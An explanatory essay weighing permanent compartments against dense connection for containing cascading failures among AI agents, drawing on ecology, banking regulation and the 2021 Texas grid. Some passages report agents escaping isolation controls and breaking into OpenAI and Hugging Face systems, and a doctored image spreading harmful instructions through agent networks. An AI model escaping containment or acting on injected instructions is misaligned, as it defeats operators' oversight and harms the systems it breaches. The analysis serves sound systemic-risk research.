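# Modularity versus performance in containing cascading failures among AI agents

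## How failures spread among connected AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work towards a goal. It plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a payment service, checks the result and repeats, without a human directing every step. Many agents run by different parties now trade, hand tasks to one another and exchange information, forming an agent economy. In such an economy, a fault in one agent can harm others that worked well on their own. Many agents can also act wrongly in similar ways at about the same time, which is called correlated misbehaviour.

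Dividing the economy into parts with few connections between them might contain such failures, but it would also remove connections, most of which people set up because they were useful. Ecologists, power engineers and economists have studied this trade-off for decades in food webs, electricity grids and supply chains. Their results concern species, generators and firms, so applying any of them to AI agents is an inference unless someone has tested it on agents.

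### Networks, modules and the measure Q

Eight bakeries that swap sourdough starter, four in each of two villages, are a simple example of a network. Every baker swaps with the other three in the same village, and one pair of bakers also swaps between villages. The bakeries are the network's nodes and the swapping arrangements are its links. There are thirteen links, six in each village and one between the villages. Eight nodes could have at most 28 links, so the network's connectance, the share of possible links that exist, is 13/28, or about 0.46. Each village is a module (also called a compartment), which is a group of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network.

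Suppose that mould gets into one baker's starter. The neighbours who take some of it lose their own cultures, and some of them pass the mould on before they notice. This is a cascade, in which a failure in one part causes failures in others, step after step. The mould will spread quickly through the first village but can reach the second only over the one link that crosses the valley. Performance is what the network delivers when nothing is wrong, which here means the amount, quality and cost of the bread on an ordinary morning. The links that spread the mould also improve the bread, because they let bakers try each other's better cultures.

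Modularity is the degree to which links fall inside modules, beyond what chance would give. The usual measure is Q:

Q = (links observed inside modules − links expected inside modules) ÷ all links

The expected number comes from an imaginary network in which every node keeps its number of links but draws its partners at random. For a network with m links this works out as

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

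where the sum runs over the modules, L is the number of links inside a module, and d adds up the links of each node in it (so that a link inside the module counts twice and a link leaving it counts once). In the bakery network m is 13, and each village has L = 6 and d = 13. Q is therefore 2 × [6/13 − (13/26)²], or 0.42. Chance would have put six and a half links inside the villages, and in fact there are twelve. Two equal modules can reach 0.5 at most, when no link joins them; with more modules the ceiling rises towards 1.

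Connectance and modularity are different properties. If the bakers rearrange their thirteen links so that three lie inside each village and seven cross the valley, connectance stays at 0.46 but Q drops to −0.04, so the network effectively has no modules. If all eight bakers swap with one another, connectance rises to 1 and Q is −0.07. Q also depends on where one draws the boundaries between modules. In this example, the boundaries are those of the villages. When no boundaries are given beforehand, analysts usually search for the division that gives the highest Q.

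### Contagion and common cause

Suppose a fraudster sends a false invoice to a company that uses an AI agent to read its incoming mail. The agent extracts the amount and files it as a purchase record. A bookkeeping agent finds the record, which now looks like any other internal document, and schedules a payment. A third agent transfers the money, and a fourth, which forecasts costs, raises its estimate for the next month. Each agent after the first went wrong because of what it received from another agent. This spread of failure from node to node along links is called contagion. If the bookkeeping agent had compared the invoice with the company's orders, the failure would have stopped there.

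In the second case, the failures have a common cause, which is a flaw or trigger that many nodes share and that makes them fail together without any link between them. A developer releases an update to its model on a Tuesday night, and the updated model misreads dates that put the day before the month. By Wednesday morning, thousands of agents that run on the model are booking the wrong days at clinics, hauliers and law firms that have no dealings with one another. Cutting every link between the agents on Tuesday afternoon would not have prevented these errors, because the flaw is in the model they all run on.

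*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of failure under the heading of network effects. The report comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. To show how errors build up along a chain, Hammond, Chan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each article from the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Models have improved so much since then that this rate of decline is only of historical interest. But errors should still build up with any model that makes some mistakes and cannot go back to the original, because each rewrite starts from a text that already contains the earlier errors.

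Contagion can also be deliberate and very fast. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others in which a single doctored image caused harmful instructions to spread through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew with the logarithm of its size, so each doubling added roughly the same small number of steps.

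Hammond and colleagues' account of common causes starts with the cost of training. Only well-resourced companies can build the leading models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models and share their weaknesses. The models' training data also overlap. When many agents rely on the same model, data or rules, this is called a monoculture. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add that an operator can start many copies of an agent from one specification, and the same flaw then appears in every copy. They see no counterpart to this among human workers, who each think for themselves.

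A common cause of failure can also be described as contagion from a very well-connected node. Hammond and colleagues draw it this way, with the underlying model as a hub to which all its agents connect. The drawing is valid, but it obscures a practical difference between the two kinds of link. A firm that stops its agents from dealing with other firms' agents cuts the links between agents but leaves the link to the model in place.

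Actual incidents will often combine contagion with a common origin. The agents with the faulty dates send their wrong bookings to other agents, some of which run on a sound model. Contagion can also give many agents the same fault, as a common origin would. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, calls this "strong coupling": agents rely on one another even when the others' actions do harm, and so converge on the same bad pattern. A fault shared by many agents may therefore have come from a common origin or spread from one agent to another.

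### How agents are connected in late 2026

Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, give the best description of ordinary business use. Most of the delegation chains they found were short. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex start worker agents and give each one part of the job. In customer service, a router agent may hand a query to a specialist agent, usually with the whole context. Often only one agent is active at a time, so misunderstandings are less likely to build up. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a firm deliberately connect agents across several of its business functions.

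Agents of the same firm more often interact by accident, through documents, calendars and codebases that several of them read and edit. These interactions count as links under the definition given by Reid and colleagues, which covers any channel through which one agent affects another, whether a message, a structured request to a program or a shared file system. They call the medium underneath a link the substrate. A record of the messages that agents send one another would therefore give a very incomplete map of the network, because shared memory and shared tools connect even agents that have never exchanged messages.

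Common protocols make it easier to connect agents from different makers. The Model Context Protocol defines how an agent uses tools and data sources, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol defines how agents describe their skills and hand over tasks. Agents can use such protocols to find partners while they are running. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) list this partner discovery, designers' decisions and the uneven activity of agents among the factors that determine which agents interact. Because many agents share a widely used protocol, a flaw in it would be a common cause of failure.

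Dealings between organisations are at an earlier stage. A firm has less control over what happens when it sends its agent into a marketplace that several organisations run under agreed rules, and less still on the open internet, where no common authority exists. Most of the outward-facing agents that Reid and colleagues came across had narrow duties, such as turning submitted documents into structured data. They were still unsure what a flexible, highly autonomous agent could usefully do in that position. Finance is a partial exception. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues already counted trading in million-dollar assets among the tasks of groups of advanced agents. Private users have also moved faster than firms. Their general-purpose agents, such as OpenClaw and Hermes, pursue open-ended requests and have begun to appear as customers of companies' services, without first being approved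 by a risk department.

Some platforms exist only for agents. The best known is Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site where agents post, comment and vote while their owners watch. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta agreed to buy it in March 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Much as on human forums, activity was very unequal, popularity followed a power law (a few posts drew an enormous share of the attention), and interest in a post faded with time. These figures need some caution because, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, weak security allowed people to pose as agents, and people had staged some of the most famous posts.

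Such inequality affects how failures spread, as Passaro and colleagues found in simulations of 10,000 agents. Pairs of agents tried to agree on a word, using tables of response probabilities taken from four language models instead of the live models. The researchers then planted agents that always insisted on a rival word. On the network with the most unequal connections, the planted agents had to make up about 3% of the population to overturn the established word when placed in the best-connected positions, 16% when placed at random and 35% when placed in the least connected positions. These figures are medians, and results differed considerably between models. Agreeing on a word is far simpler than trading, so the percentages should not be applied to markets. But the simulations indicate how much can depend on agents' positions, even when the agents themselves stay the same.

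The most serious known case of misconduct among connected agents occurred in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal security tests and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, cited by Passaro and colleagues. The misconduct had a common cause, because one unreleased model drove most of the activity, but it also spread by contagion, because the agents influenced one another through their messages.

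### What counts as a systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole market or financial system. Hammond and colleagues apply it to AI failures that fit neither of the usual categories, misuse and accident. These failures can happen without anyone intending harm and without a serious defect in any single agent. The agents' failures may become correlated in unanticipated ways, or small faults that would be tolerable in isolation may compound. Their taxonomy names three ways in which groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make failure more likely, including network effects. They expect networks of agents to be faster than human ones, larger because software is easy to copy, and denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with almost any partner. The firms that Reid and colleagues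 consulted a year and a half later did not yet have networks that dense.

Darius and colleagues define a systemic risk as the risk of an event that significantly impairs a system of people and technology, or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. This includes blackouts as well as slow processes such as political polarisation through social media. They list seventeen risks in seven categories, drawn from the literature and from two invented scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. The list therefore describes possible events without estimating how often they would occur.

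Darius and colleagues consider only risks that emerge from interaction between agents. Taken strictly, this excludes a faulty update that hits thousands of unconnected agents overnight, however great the damage. Hammond and colleagues treat such an update as a standard example of a correlated failure. Their scope is more useful for deciding how to arrange an agent economy, because failures harm people whether or not they spread through links between agents.

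Unusually, however, Darius and colleagues also count too little connection as a risk. They cite experiments by Altmann and others in which two agents had to collect items in a simulated space. Neither agent was faulty, but because they could not communicate, they chased each other instead of splitting up to cover the area, and in a second layout they blocked each other in a narrow passage.

Bariach (2026) warns in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that agents which are each aligned, meaning that they act in accordance with human values, may not form an aligned collective, and that no environment will contain only aligned agents. The essay compares them to a fishing fleet in which ninety boats turn back at a warning of whales while ten sail on and return with a catch. The next time, fewer captains may turn back. This is only an analogy, but the more general claim has some experimental support.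 Darius and colleagues report a study by Erisken and others in which adding together the results of individual language models did not predict how a group of them would behave. Testing agents one at a time therefore does not show how they should be connected.

### Four ways to arrange an agent economy

Some would permanently divide agents into modules with few, guarded links between them, as in the "sandbox economies" that some researchers propose. Others would link agents widely and have them share reserves, such as spare capacity or money, so that many partners absorb each loss. A third group would keep the network connected in normal times and separate it only in an emergency, as grid operators do when they use islanding to split a power grid into parts that run on their own. A fourth would focus on removing shared causes of failure by having agents use different models, data and rules,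 so that no single flaw can affect them all at once.

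## The case for permanent compartments

A designer who wants permanent compartments draws the boundaries before anything goes wrong. Agents interact freely within a module, but even in normal operation the few links between modules carry only certain kinds of traffic, such as orders below a fixed sum from registered customers.

This design is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure in time. If a false invoice misleads the bookkeeping agents in one module, there is no link to carry it to agents in the next module, even if no monitor has raised an alarm. This is valuable because a cascade as fast as the one from the doctored image would leave a human supervisor very little time to find the source and cut it off.

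Compartments also contain failures that nobody has foreseen. A filter for malicious messages catches the kinds its makers know about, but removing a link stops everything that would have travelled over it. A link that carries only permitted types of message gives less protection than no link, because an otherwise valid order with a wrong price will still get through. A designer can permit fewer types, but each one removed also blocks some legitimate business.

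When a module fails, the others still have working agents, clean records and money, which their owners can use to rebuild it. A densely connected economy that has failed throughout may have nothing sound left to rebuild from.

### Springtails, seaweed and seagrass

Ecologists began to speculate in the 1970s that modular systems contain damage better than others, but for decades they had no experiment to support the idea, according to Sales-Pardo (2017), in *The Importance of Being Modular*. In the first such experiment, described in *Effects of Network Modularity on the Spread of Perturbation Impact*, Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues (2017) kept hundreds of springtails, tiny animals that live in soil, in patches joined by plastic tubes. The animals could move freely between patches. The researchers drastically cut the population of one patch and used image-recognition software to track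 the numbers in all the others.

Patches far from the damage would probably suffer less in any network, so a fair test has to separate the effect of modules from the effect of distance. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), an early conference report on the work, therefore compared patches the same number of links away from the damaged one. Those in the same module as the damaged patch held fewer animals than those in other modules. In the highly modular networks of the 2017 study, the damage did not spread beyond the module where it began.

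Gilarranz and colleagues then used a mathematical model of the same system to look for disadvantages of modularity. When nothing disturbed the network, the more modular versions had smaller total populations, presumably because animals in crowded patches had fewer routes to emptier ones. Even a small local disturbance was enough to offset this disadvantage, since most patches escaped its effects. The disadvantage is also less certain than the containment, because it appeared only in the model. When the team compared networks of equal size but different modularity in 2014, they saw no trend in the number of animals.

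If agents behave in the same way, the choice depends on how often failures occur. Let c be the output that missing links cost on an ordinary day, S the output that compartments save when a failure happens, and p the chance of a failure on any given day. Compartments are worth having when

p × S > c

Suppose permanent compartments reduce daily output by 1% and save fifty days' output per failure. They then save more output than they lose if failures occur more often than once in 5,000 days, or about fourteen years. If they reduced output by 20%, failures would have to occur more often than once in 250 days. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why defenders of compartments can accept a small daily loss even if they expect serious failures to be rare.

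How much performance modularity sacrifices may depend on how the experimenters built the links. In *Beyond network-based approaches*, Argote, Geslin and colleagues (2026) kept the same species of springtail for twelve weeks in two kinds of miniature landscape. In one, tubes joined four patches, as in the earlier experiment. In the other, the patches lay in a sheet of felt, where springtails struggle to move and soon die, and some of these landscapes had strips or squares of cotton to help the animals across. When the patches were 38 centimetres apart, the largest total populations developed in landscapes with no connections, because the animals stayed where they were and reproduced. At 5 centimetres, the total did not differ significantly between designs. Tubes spare the animals most of the dangers of travel, so experiments that rely on them give a false picture of movement, survival and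 reproduction. The result does not contradict the containment effect, but it casts doubt on the assumption that more links always improve performance in normal times.

*Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks* (Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues, 2025) provides outdoor evidence from the rocky shore of Capraia, an Italian island. The study used a brown seaweed that forms a canopy over the rock. Where the canopy disappears, low mats of algae called turf move in and spread sideways. The team laid out three networks, each with three modules of five plots measuring 30 by 30 centimetres, and connected the plots with corridors where they had removed half the canopy. In 2018 they stripped four of the five plots in the central module of each network, and they returned every summer from 2019 to 2023.

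Turf covered about 30% of the stripped plots at first and about 70% in later years. It also invaded the fifth, untouched plot of the central module significantly more than comparable plots in the neighbouring modules. These measurements come from fmread's summary of the research paper *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks*. All three networks on the shore were modular, so Mintrone and colleagues compared them with random networks only in a computer model. fmread reports that in the model, the affected area was on average 30–60% larger in the random networks.

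A master's thesis from the University of Pisa makes the comparison that the seaweed study lacks. In *Effetti della modularita sulla propagazione delle perturbazioni nella prateria di Posidonia oceanica*, Proserpio (2022) set up six networks in a seagrass meadow near Livorno, three modular and three random. Each had ten plots and fourteen links, so the number of links could not explain a difference between the two types. Proserpio completely thinned three plots in every network, let turf settle there for six months and then opened the links. By August 2021 the turf had spread less in the modular networks.

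Some of the modular networks' advantage may come from their damage being more concentrated. In those networks the three thinned plots were all in the same module, but in the random networks Proserpio chose them at random. If the damage had started in every module, the boundaries might have made little difference.

### Dividing banks

Haldane and May brought the ecologists' idea to finance in 2011. Andrew Haldane worked at the Bank of England, and Robert May was an Oxford zoologist who had shown in the 1970s that large random ecosystems become unstable when their links are too many or too strong. Haldane and May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, describe a deliberately simple model in which all banks have the same size and capital, and each has borrowed from z others. In this model θ is the share of a bank's assets that consists of loans to other banks, γ is its capital as a share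 of its assets, and f is the fraction of its remaining assets that a shock destroys. The bank fails if

f × (1 − θ) > γ

and its lenders then divide the losses that its capital could not cover, up to the amount they lent.

Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks. It has also borrowed 20 from other banks. A shock destroys 30% of the other 80 in assets, so the bank loses 24 and fails. Its capital absorbs 4 of the loss, and its lenders lose the remaining 20 between them. With four lenders, each loses 5, which is more than its own capital, and fails too, whereas with ten, each loses 2 and survives.

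On this evidence, more links make banks safer, which is an argument against compartments. Haldane and May accept this argument for losses on loans but add that failures that reach the later rounds bring down more banks in a well-connected system. They also describe two kinds of contagion that extra links do not dilute. Failing banks may sell assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of such assets at every other bank that owns them, and the damage grows with each failure. Banks short of cash may call in their loans, and their borrowers then tend to call in theirs.

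The model also supports separating a bank's activities. A bank that has borrowed nothing from other banks cannot harm them by defaulting, and a bank that holds only loans to other banks is safe from an outside shock of this kind. The system is most fragile between these extremes. Haldane and May very roughly associate this middle range with banks that combine high-street and investment banking.

Haldane and May's wider recommendation of modularity has less support from the model. Banks in the model lend to one another at random or all behave like the average bank, so it cannot show how a modular banking system would fare. Haldane and May rely instead on other networks that people divide on purpose, such as personal computers, managed forests and utility grids. Their financial example is the Volcker rule, then a US proposal to separate risky trading from the rest of a bank's business.

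Britain chose a stricter separation, called ring-fencing. Since January 2019 the largest banks have had to put their ordinary retail business into a separate legal entity, which is barred from most investment banking and faces limits on lending to other financial institutions. Five groups now have such an entity: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) describes this as a "circuit breaker", but unlike an electrical breaker, a ring-fence keeps the businesses separate at all times and does not have to be tripped.

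An independent review led by Keith Skeoch concluded in 2022 that ring-fencing had made the major retail banks more resilient and had given supervisors a clearer view of them. Ring-fencing was one of several reforms after the financial crisis, so it is hard to say how much of the overall improvement in bank safety came from it. A growing company that needs a more complex product, however, may have to move to the part of its bank outside the fence, or to another lender, and may then pay more for credit because the cheaper funding from retail deposits stays inside the fence. Between 2010 and 2019, those deposits were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper than wholesale funding.

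Partly for this reason, the government now wants to loosen the rules. HM Treasury's *Ring Fencing Consultation* (2026), which invited responses until 8 September, proposes letting ring-fenced banks carry out activities that the law currently forbids, within an allowance of up to 10% of their risk-weighted assets for credit risk (loans and similar assets, weighted by risk). The Treasury estimates that this could release up to £80 billion of financing. It also plans to let supervisors drop ring-fencing rules where newer regulations, such as those for dealing with failing banks, already give the same protection.

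The reform may well be sensible, since the core of the fence will remain. But it shows that "permanent" compartments last only as long as people support them. Companies notice a boundary's drawbacks whenever they want to cross it, but they see its benefit only in a crisis. An agent economy would probably face the same pressure, perhaps sooner, because agents' owners can count the transactions they lose.

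### Sandbox economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose boundaries for AI agents in particular. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and they classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy may be created intentionally, such as a test market that researchers build, or it may emerge without a plan as people adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the sandbox can affect the human economy outside it, and vice versa.

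Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone intervenes. In practice, agents would then be taking part in the existing economy. The researchers call permeability the "critical and controllable design variable", although no single actor controls it. Even after a market has formed, rules can change what crosses its boundary, and this determines whether a crash among agents reaches people's savings. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar event in a permeable sandbox could do widespread harm outside it. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, Tomašev and colleagues want the safeguards in place beforehand. This need to prepare in advance is also the main argument for compartments.

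One possible safeguard is a separate currency for agents. Suppose two personal assistants bid against each other for the same holiday flat for their users. One gives way, and the winner pays the loser compensation in agent currency, which the loser can spend on a later request. If prices in this market collapse, pounds and dollars are unaffected until someone exchanges agent money for them. The operator can set limits at the point of exchange and have humans check unusual transactions.

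The same example shows why Tomašev and colleagues consider a fully sealed sandbox useless. The assistants can bargain inside it, but neither can pay the owner of the flat, so neither can book the holiday. Agents are valuable because they deal with people and ordinary businesses, and every such interaction must cross the boundary. A sealed market is still useful for tests, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high-risk sectors may need to try out their agents in one first.

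The proposal is conceptual, and its main boundary surrounds the whole agent economy. That boundary could protect people from a crash among agents, but it would not protect one group of agents from another. Compartments would need further boundaries inside the sandbox, which Tomašev and colleagues mention only briefly, as semi-isolated market partitions. They also point out that insulation depends on how much economic activity passes through the sandbox. If most of a country's trade took place there, a collapse inside it would be an economic crisis even if nothing crossed the boundary.

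### Shocks that begin in every module

The experiments with living systems all began with local damage to one patch of springtails, four seaweed plots in one module, or three seagrass plots that were side by side in the modular networks. A faulty model update, like the one that misread dates, could hit every module at once and leave no unaffected module to help the others.

Defenders of compartments can reply that Haldane and May recommended diversity among banks as well as modularity, because identical banks are more likely to collapse all at once, even if each is individually safer. On this view, compartments deal with contagion, but failures with a common cause need some other measure.

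A second reply is that many shared flaws do harm only when something triggers them. A million agents may all have a flaw that makes them obey instructions hidden in a document, but only those that receive the document will act on it. If the instruction has to travel from agent to agent, a boundary can confine it to one module despite the shared flaw. This reply does not cover faults such as the misread dates, which appear as soon as an agent does its ordinary work.

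Compartments could also help developers introduce changes gradually. A developer could update one module, wait a week and then update the next. This use of compartments gives up the advantage of working without an alarm, because someone would still have to notice that the first module was booking the wrong days, but they would have days to notice instead of seconds.

### Links that agents make for themselves

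The springtails in the experiment could move only through the tubes that the researchers gave them. Agents can find new partners, affect one another through shared files or, as in the Hugging Face incident, break through the controls around them. A compartment of agents may therefore have more ways out than its designer planned.

The researchers could not fully control how algae spread in the seaweed experiment. Algae can settle from the water as well as spread along the rock, and Mintrone and colleagues only partially thinned the corridors to limit this. They had expected the protection from modules to increase with distance from the damage but found no significant effect, which they attribute to waves and other disturbances at the edges of the networks. The modules still confined most of the turf. A leaky boundary can evidently be useful, at least when what leaks through is slow and has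 no aim of its own, but an agent that looks for a way around the boundary is harder to contain.

Defenders' best answer is to place the boundary where agents have no substitute for the service they need. An agent may find a new way to send a message, but it cannot settle a payment without a payment system, or turn agent currency into pounds without an exchange that accepts it. Such a boundary should contain financial losses reasonably well, but it protects much less against false information and malicious instructions, which can spread without any payment.

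Modules among agents would probably need constant maintenance, though some defenders may hope that they will form without much help, as they do in nature. Gilarranz (2020), in *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks*, found that networks of habitats become modular simply because habitat is denser in some places than in others and organisms move between nearby patches. Agents have no comparable geography, since they can message another continent as easily as the next office. Language, law and trade secrets may still keep some of them apart, and Tomašev and colleagues allow that practical difficulties in transactions between humans and AIs could also make a sandbox less permeable. But common protocols are meant to remove such difficulties.

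### Rebuilding a failed module

Links between modules let in help as well as failures. *Exotic Plant Infestation Is Associated with Decreased Modularity*, a study of plants and their pollinators on North American prairie, warns that very isolated modules can be more vulnerable to chance events because they lack the species with ties to several modules that could rescue them. An intermediate level of modularity may therefore be best. *The Roles of Space and Food-Web Complexity in Mediating Ecological Recovery* (Gawecka, Barbour and colleagues, 2025) found in models and experiments that the number and placement of communities affect how species colonise empty patches. In the springtail landscapes of Argote and colleagues, too, the designs without connections had the fewest animals in the initially empty patches when those patches were close together, even though total populations were similar.

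A springtail has to walk to an empty patch, but an operator can restore an agent from a stored copy or open a temporary link to a healthy module. Opening a link for repairs is less urgent than closing one during a cascade, so operators can take their time. But they have to find the fault first. If they restore agents from copies that already contain it, or reconnect the module while its shared files still contain corrupted records, the failure will start again and may spread to the healthy module.

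## The case for dense connection and shared reserves

An operator who has to open a link before repairing a failed module must first notice the failure and find a healthy partner. Supporters of dense connection would open the links in advance. Agents could deal with almost any other agent, and their owners would share reserves such as spare computing capacity, clean copies of records and a common fund against losses. Many partners would then share the losses from each failure. In Haldane and May's model, a failed bank's losses bring down its lenders when four of them share the losses, but not when ten do.

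Supporters of dense connection argue that links that spread harm and errors among agents also carry help and corrections. They add that links let agents specialise, and that specialisation produces most of an economy's output.

### The arithmetic of sharing

Suppose a hundred firms each depend on one agent, and each agent has a 2% chance of failing on a given day. If every firm keeps its own spare, they need a hundred spares. If they share, six spares are enough on 99.6% of days, because only two agents fail on an average day. Dividing the firms into ten separate modules of ten loses much of this saving. With two spares in each module, the firms keep twenty in all, more than three times as many as in the shared pool, yet every module has enough on only 99.1% of days.

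The figures are invented, and they assume that agents fail independently. If a faulty update stops all hundred agents at once, six spares can help only six firms, or none if the spares have the same update.

### Recolonising empty habitats

A species that dies out in one pond may survive in others, and migrants can later bring it back. Gravel, Canard and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence Increases with Diversity and Connectance in Trophic Metacommunities*, modelled this recolonisation for whole food webs. In their model a species occupies a fraction p of many habitat patches. It colonises new patches at rate c and dies out in occupied ones at rate e, but it can live only in the fraction h of patches where it finds food. The occupied fraction changes according to

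dp/dt = c × p × (h − p) − e × p

and settles at h − e/c. The species therefore survives only if h is larger than e/c.

With c = 0.2 and e = 0.05, e/c is 0.25. A plant that can grow anywhere ends up in 75% of patches. A herbivore that eats only this plant occupies 50%, and a predator that eats only the herbivore occupies 25%. A fourth species that depended on the predator would find too few patches and die out everywhere. A varied diet removes much of this danger. If C is the chance that a consumer can eat any given species, then it finds food among n species with probability

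1 − (1 − C)ⁿ

With ten species present, doubling C from 0.1 to 0.2 raises this probability from 65% to 89%.

Connectance (C) here refers to feeding links in the food web, not routes between patches. When Gravel and colleagues simulated artificial food webs across 250 patches, more species survived if connectance, the number of species or the colonisation rate was higher. In 175 published food webs, survival still rose with the number of species but was unrelated to connectance, because the webs differed so much in their share of plants.

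By inference, the model supports designing agents that can work with many alternative services and quickly replacing failed agents with working ones. The simulations include some spreading harm, because predators also colonise new patches and can make their prey there more likely to die out. But an extinction in one patch does not spread to the next as a contagious failure would, so the model is a weak test of whether the benefits of links outweigh the damage they spread.

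*Spatial compartmentation and food web stability* (Mougi, 2018) also allows disturbances to spread. It models two food webs in separate habitats with a boundary habitat between them. Mougi varied the share of species that migrate and the strength of their migration, generated 1,000 random communities for each setting, and counted how many returned to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Communities with many migrating species and strong migration were stable more often than strongly compartmented ones. In large systems of 200 species, stability was rare when migration was very weak or very strong. It was most common when migration was moderate, and within that range less compartmented food webs were more stable.

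The springtail experiment, which seems to contradict this result, tested a different kind of disturbance. Gilarranz and colleagues removed most of the animals from one patch and tracked the damage, whereas Mougi calculated whether a community recovers from a small disturbance. A cascade among agents is more like the removal, and the experiment used real animals, so it deserves more weight for large local failures. Mougi's result matters more for small, everyday disturbances. It favours moderate coupling, as do some models of load-sharing between power grids, so it gives little support to the densest designs.

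### Texas in February 2021

The Texas power grid is close to being a permanent compartment. Its operator, ERCOT, manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand and has only a few controlled links to other grids. In February 2021, arctic cold froze power stations and gas wells across Texas and neighbouring states. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint inquiry by the US federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body responsible for grid reliability standards (NERC), lets readers compare ERCOT with two better-connected neighbours, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and the southern region of the Midcontinent operator, MISO. The durations in the table come from FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021).

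| | Texas | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average generation unavailable, over two to four days | 34,000 MW | 20,000 MW | 14,500 MW |
| The same as a share of installed capacity | 28% | 21% | 35% |
| Largest cut to customers for lack of power | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | 700 MW |
| Duration of these cuts | nearly three days | about five hours in total | over two hours |

The percentages are rough, because installed capacity counts wind farms at full output, which they seldom reach. But they suggest that the share of power stations lost does not by itself explain why Texas suffered so much more.

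Texas could import at most 1,220 MW, about 6% of what it had to cut. Flows from the east into MISO reached nearly 13,000 MW, and some of this power went on to SPP. The east could help because it had escaped the arctic weather. In Texas, more than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 people died during the event, most from causes connected with the outages.

The whole Texas grid also came close to collapse. Its frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, stayed below 59.4 hertz for over four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, another 17,000 MW of generation could have disconnected automatically. A complete blackout would have been hard to reverse, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Texas had 28 units intended to restart the grid without outside power, but 82% of them failed or lost output at some point in the storm, and the state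 could not rely on imports to replace them.

Texas is the strongest real case for supporters of dense connection. Its isolation kept out help from neighbouring grids but gave no protection from the cold, a common cause of failure that did not spread through power lines. Texas and its neighbours also differed in weather and winter preparation, so the links cannot explain the whole gap in outcomes.

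Heavy flows between regions and the loss of local power stations overloaded lines in MISO, which had to cut off a combined 2,000 MW of demand at various times to protect them. MISO also reduced the power it was passing on to SPP, which worsened SPP's shortage, and SPP then had to make its largest cut. That cut was still only about a seventh of the one in Texas.

### Links that carry corrections

The bookkeeping agent could have checked the false invoice only with access to the company's orders. Supporters of dense connection conclude that cutting links can let errors through as well as keep them out.

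Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, measured how much such checks help. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. Tools, instructions and the overall computing budget stayed the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

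- In an independent team, three agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gave out the work to three agents and checked the results.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debated with one another.
- In a hybrid team, an orchestrator led the work and the agents could also talk among themselves.

Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks on average, while independent teams completed only 37.0%. Centralised teams completed 46.3%, decentralised teams 47.7% and hybrid teams 45.2%. Communication made up for the loss from splitting the work, but on average it gave almost no advantage over a single agent.

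The study's best-known result is that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These amplification factors estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra effort coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The amplification factors also did not significantly predict performance by themselves once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

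The breakdown by type of error is better evidence that errors were corrected. Failures to use information from earlier steps occurred at rates of 16–25% in the baseline, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised teams, where the orchestrator could supply what a worker had missed. But communication also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. These errors occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most kinds of links.

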